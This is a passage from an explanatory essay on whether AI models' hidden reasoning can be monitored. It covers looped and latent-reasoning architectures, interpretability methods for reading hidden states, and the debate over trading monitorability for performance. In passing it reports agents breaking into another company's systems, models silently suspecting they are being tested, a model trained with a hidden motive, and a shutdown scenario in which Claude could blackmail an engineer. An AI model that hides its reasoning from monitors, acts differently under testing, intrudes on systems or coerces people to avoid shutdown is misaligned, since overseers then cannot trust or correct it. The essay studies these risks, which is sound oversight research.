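That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer tends to be easier to monitor than a larger one of equal capability. Their result suggests that Sol is probably somewhat harder to monitor than Luna, and people may not have worried only because the difference was small. Raschka is right, though, that shorter reasoning isn't evidence of loops in particular, since better training would also shorten it.

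Raschka describes an August 2026 paper on a "full-bandwidth transformer", which adds the last token's final hidden state to the next input. This feedback shortened a 1-billion-parameter base model's written reasoning on competition mathematics without reducing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. The result may not apply to Astra, because this design passes states from one token to the next, whereas looped layers repeat the computation within a token.

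According to Fortune (2026), looping can reduce the computing power that a model needs for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the most advanced models. Repeated layers take as much computation as separate ones, so the saving has to come from reaching the same quality with a smaller model or fewer written tokens. Raschka cites a September 2026 study that matched looped and ordinary models for computation per token, and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. That gain is useful to a developer but modest, and better prediction may itself reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning.

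### What the critics object to

Greenblatt was alarmed by what the report might mean if it was true, and others reacted similarly. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that the techniques OpenAI was exploring might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Marcus argued that better monitoring might have prevented an incident earlier in the year, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) made a legal case against unmonitorable AI in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that it undermines accountability.

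If Pachocki's figure is correct, the fear that Astra already does most of its reasoning in hidden states is unfounded. The objection that a leading company shouldn't take even a small step in this direction would still apply. Hashim reports that some critics want a norm against ever trading monitorability for performance, and see any such step as irreversible. The argument for a strict rule is that each extra loop looks harmless compared with the last, and that competitors will feel free to add as many as OpenAI does. Pachocki shares part of this concern, since the reply's stated purpose was to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" that he feared confused reporting would start.

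However, a strict rule against loops would forbid running the layers twice but allow a model with twice as many separate layers, even though its opaque serial depth is about the same. A limit on depth would be more consistent, but it wouldn't capture the effect of better pretraining. Reporting the results of monitorability tests would cover both depth and pretraining. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

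### Training models to write more

If much of the useful text comes from habit, developers might be able to strengthen the habit. They could reward a model when a monitor can read its reasoning, but this could teach the model to write whatever the monitor rates highly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misbehaviour. It rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output, so that reading the reasoning helps people predict what the model will do.

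The training improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The cause was compressed reasoning in one model, training against a monitor in another, and training on artificial documents in the third. In models without this problem, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

The researchers built or chose these models for the experiment and didn't try the method on anything like Astra. The method also can't restore the necessity argument, because a model that could do a task in its hidden states would still be able to, and would write out the steps only because training had rewarded it for doing so. While the effect of that training lasts, a monitor may have more to read than the architecture alone would guarantee. The experiments on weakened models don't show whether the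 effect would last in a model with a strong reason to leave something out, which is a much harder question.

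## Can hidden reasoning steps be read?

A reasoning step that a model leaves out of its text may still exist in its hidden states. Researchers can record those states, but interpreting them is harder. A GPT-2 model trained with Coconut solves a math problem in six continuous thoughts, which consist of 4,608 numbers with no obvious meaning.

If reasoning moved out of text, people could still watch what a model does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. But actions often fit several explanations. If an agent deletes a log file, the command doesn't show whether the agent thought the file was temporary or wanted to remove evidence. A line of written reasoning might have shown which, and anyone could have searched for it without special tools.

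### Projections, probes and swaps

The simplest way to read a state is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. At the end of an ordinary forward pass, the model gives each token v a score,

z_v = u_v · norm(h),

where h is the last hidden state, norm rescales it, and u_v is a vector that the model has learned for that token. Researchers apply the same formula to states from which the model wouldn't normally pick a token, such as a continuous thought or a state halfway up the stack, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

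Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give an example from Coconut. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus took her. The top tokens for the first state included 3 and 10, and the next state had 30 in first place. Two states later the top tokens included 5 and 8, then came 40, and the last state gave 70. (One state in between gave "whereas", so the readings aren't always this tidy.)

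A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They run the model on many problems, record the state at one position and layer, and label it with the value they are looking for, such as the first intermediate result. They then fit a formula such as

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where training sets W and b so that p gives the correct value a high probability, and test it on new problems. The direction that Cox and colleagues used to predict "yes" and "no" answers is a simple probe. Probes can find values that the model stores in a form unlike any token, but they can also find information that the model never uses.

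Activation patching tests whether a model uses the value stored in a thought. Suppose the first step of one problem gives 8, and the first step of another gives 9. Researchers run the model on the first problem and save a thought, then run it on the second and replace the thought in the same position with the saved one. If the second problem's answer changes to what it would be with 8 instead of 9, the model was using the value stored there. A cruder version erases the thought, either by removing it or by replacing it with zeros, noise or an average. A wrong answer is then harder to interpret, because a network may fail on any input unlike those it saw in training.

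### Intermediate results in CODI and Coconut

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used all three methods on a three-layer CODI model. It reads a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. Starting from s₁ = x₁, each step multiplies the running value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 55 − 50 = 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Vocabulary projection found s₂ in all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and a probe found it with near certainty.

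The researchers then changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and copied in states from the correct run one position at a time. Copying the state at the marker that opens the thoughts restored every answer. Copying it at the first thought restored about 80%, and at the second about 70%. Copying it at later thoughts restored none, although s₂ was still readable in them. The last input didn't go through the thoughts, because the model read it directly from the question at the answer position.

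With three calculation steps, both intermediate values appeared in the thoughts. With four or more, only the last one or two did. Liang and Pan attribute this to the task, because early inputs often stop mattering in a long chain and a model can answer using only the end of it. For example, multiplying 3, 8 or 13 by 10 leaves the same remainder of 30, so the model no longer needs to know which number it had. With a prime modulus, different values stay different unless the multiplier is zero, so the model has to keep track of the whole history. In that case the small model's accuracy dropped, it mostly failed when it needed a long chain, and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read.

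Another analysis examined a one-billion-parameter CODI model trained on math word problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then every member recruits 2 more. The model's third thought contained 8, the team's size after the first round, and its fifth contained 16, the number of people recruited in the second, which add up to the answer, 24. Replacing either thought with an average from other problems with the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, while an average from problems with different values lowered it. Pasting a different value into the fifth thought produced the answer implied by that value much more often than pasting in a random vector did, but still not very often, probably because the model could still work from the numbers in the question. When the researchers blurred those numbers, the thoughts alone brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared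 with 55% on the intact problems.

Those problems all had the same structure, which makes the steps easy to locate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions to the more varied problems in GSM8K. They counted a solution as found if every step's result was among the top ten tokens of some thought and the step's inputs appeared in earlier thoughts or in the question. They found at least one correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. Solutions taken from other problems turned up at most 8% of the time.

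The test itself creates part of that last gap, because a borrowed solution rarely uses the numbers in the question. If those numbers don't count, three of the four models drop to between 8% and 17%. These models seem to store results without the numbers that produced them, so the reader has to work out how each result came about.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also have a method for this when nobody knows the solution in advance. In Carmen's problem, the 40 could come from 5 × 8 or from 30 + 10. If changing the 5 in the question to a 6 makes the thought give 48, the thought held the product. With Coconut on GPT-2, they could reconstruct a complete chain for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. With Coconut on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share was up to 49 percentage points lower.

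This is a good test of what a thought contains, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the thought, because the edit also changes the question. Both methods start from written solutions, which is another reason to expect readable steps in these particular models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projection may not work on a model that learned to reason in hidden states during pretraining.

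### Thoughts that hardly affect the answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason in writing or with Coconut. They then tested the models on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and replaced the whole chain of reasoning for each question with one from an unrelated question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

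| Model | Written steps | Written steps, swapped | Coconut | Coconut, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

With Coconut, the wrong thoughts changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, but the new answers were about as good as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues call the thoughts placeholders and the method "pseudo-reasoning".

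That conclusion is too strong for Coconut in general. The models were trained to use latent thoughts on logic puzzles but tested on exam questions, most of which gain little even from written steps, so the thoughts couldn't contribute much.

The same objection applies less to *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), which trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter model on the same task, choosing a chess move. Training in stages replaced the model's written analysis with continuous thoughts, and reinforcement learning then raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing every thought with one fixed vector, or with noise of the same size, did not change the share of legal moves. Removing the thoughts lowered it slightly. Replacing them with exact zeros left only 1% of moves legal before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

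Together, the tests show that the model needed some plausible vector in those positions, but not any particular information about the board. The test with zeros alone would have suggested that the model relied on its thoughts for nearly everything. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement lies in the weights. This is convincing for legal moves, which a model can check against the position in the prompt. Reinforcement learning didn't improve the model's choice of good moves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether thoughts could help with planning several moves ahead.

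### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less when sorted by task. Most of the evidence that thoughts hold useful values comes from arithmetic, while most of the evidence against this comes from logic puzzles, exam questions and legal chess moves. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, saw the same split in GPT-2 models when they removed the thoughts at test time. Accuracy is given in percent for graph puzzles (ProsQA) and arithmetic (GSM8K).

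| Training | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with fixed tokens instead of thoughts | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, with the stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On arithmetic, Coconut without its thoughts did worse than the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got by training GPT-2 on answers alone, so part of its drop probably comes from the unfamiliar format. Oddly, the model in the last row improved without its thoughts. Its training had mixed in other stages, and in the earliest of these a Coconut model writes out its steps, so it may have gone back to writing them out.

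Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that on logic puzzles their models rarely needed any hidden reasoning steps to reach their final answer, so they looked for readable steps only in arithmetic. That order seems right, since there isn't much point in decoding a step before checking that the model needs it.

Aswal and colleagues also examined the model in the third row, which has no continuous thoughts. On graph puzzles, its states showed the same pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a parallel search, with probability concentrated on the points that lead to the target. On arithmetic, its states contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. So neither pattern is evidence that feeding a state back into the model produced the reasoning.

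But a reading of 30 in Carmen's problem can still be correct, because the model can compute at the position of a fixed token. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate values in DeepSeek-V3's states at ordinary dots. The control model shows only that such values can appear without continuous thoughts. Whether the answer depends on the 30 is a separate question, and swaps in the arithmetic models suggest that it often does. When Aswal and colleagues gave Coconut and CODI a different problem and pasted in all the thoughts from the original one, they recovered more of the original answer than when they pasted in any single thought.

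Influence also comes in degrees. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. They split the thought h into a part h_B along those directions and a remainder h_⊥, then rescaled the first part:

h′ = h_⊥ + α · h_B.

Erasing the sensitive part (α = 0) lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while erasing the same number of random directions had no effect. On graph puzzles, erasing the sensitive part made no difference, but strongly amplifying it changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. So the graph model's thoughts could affect its answers but weren't needed to produce them. This influence is weak, because the amplification of up to 100 times is far outside anything the model would produce by itself.

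### Translating a large model's activity into text

Projection works best when a state holds something like a single number. In a large model, a state in the middle of a task may combine a plan, an opinion of the user and a suspicion about the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn such a state into sentences. It uses three copies of the same language model. One stays unchanged and supplies the states. The second learns to describe a state in text, and the third learns to rebuild the state from that description alone:

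state → description → rebuilt state.

Reinforcement learning rewards the two trained copies when the rebuilt state is close to the original. Leaving something important out of a description makes the state harder to rebuild, so the descriptions should become more informative over time, as they did in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this. On SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested this suspicion for 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real use means that the descriptions don't mention tests indiscriminately. But test prompts also look more artificial than real ones, and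 the describing copy, itself a version of Claude, might have drawn its own conclusion from details in the state.

In a more controlled experiment, researchers gave a small Claude model a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other tools for reading hidden states.

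The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but they can't check an invented motive that way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training method doesn't rule out such errors, because it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. In principle, the two copies could learn to use wording that rebuilds the state well but misleads people. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods.

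Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool that takes less compute, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how small changes in a middle-layer state affect what the model goes on to produce, averages this over many positions in many texts, and lists the words that the state makes more likely. Ordinary projection instead treats the state as if it were already in the last layer's format. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that Claude can use in silent reasoning and can report when asked. They also found much more processing outside this set, which the lens doesn't translate.

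The averaging also causes errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar states, fits each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It found intermediate values more reliably. Aswal and colleagues mention a case where the original lens suggested that a model was following a certain strategy, but interventions on the matching directions didn't support this.

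Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its work towards such tools. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had stopped focusing on a full account of how models work, which had proved difficult, and turned to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

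### The same check for both kinds of evidence

Even a correct reading of a hidden state can pick up information that didn't affect the answer, just as a plausible chain of thought can include steps that didn't. Researchers can test for this by swapping or erasing a hidden value, or by editing a written step, and checking whether the answer changes. Either test can miss something the model used, because the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

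Text has the advantage that people can read exactly the same tokens as the model's later passes do. A description of a hidden state is one model's account of another's activity, and the model under study never reads it. Collecting text also takes almost no extra computation, whereas the autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every state. At 300 tokens per state, describing one layer of a 1,000-token chain of thought would take 300,000 tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts.

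Hidden states can contain what the text omits, including a motive that takes very little computation. They may also be harder for a model to edit for an observer, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can change the contents of its silent workspace when asked to think about something.

Readings of hidden states are probably most useful for deciding what to test next. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs where it didn't, descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it found the scenario contrived, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The descriptions don't establish that this suspicion stopped Claude, but one could test that by suppressing the suspicion in the hidden states and rerunning the scenario to see whether Claude still refrains.
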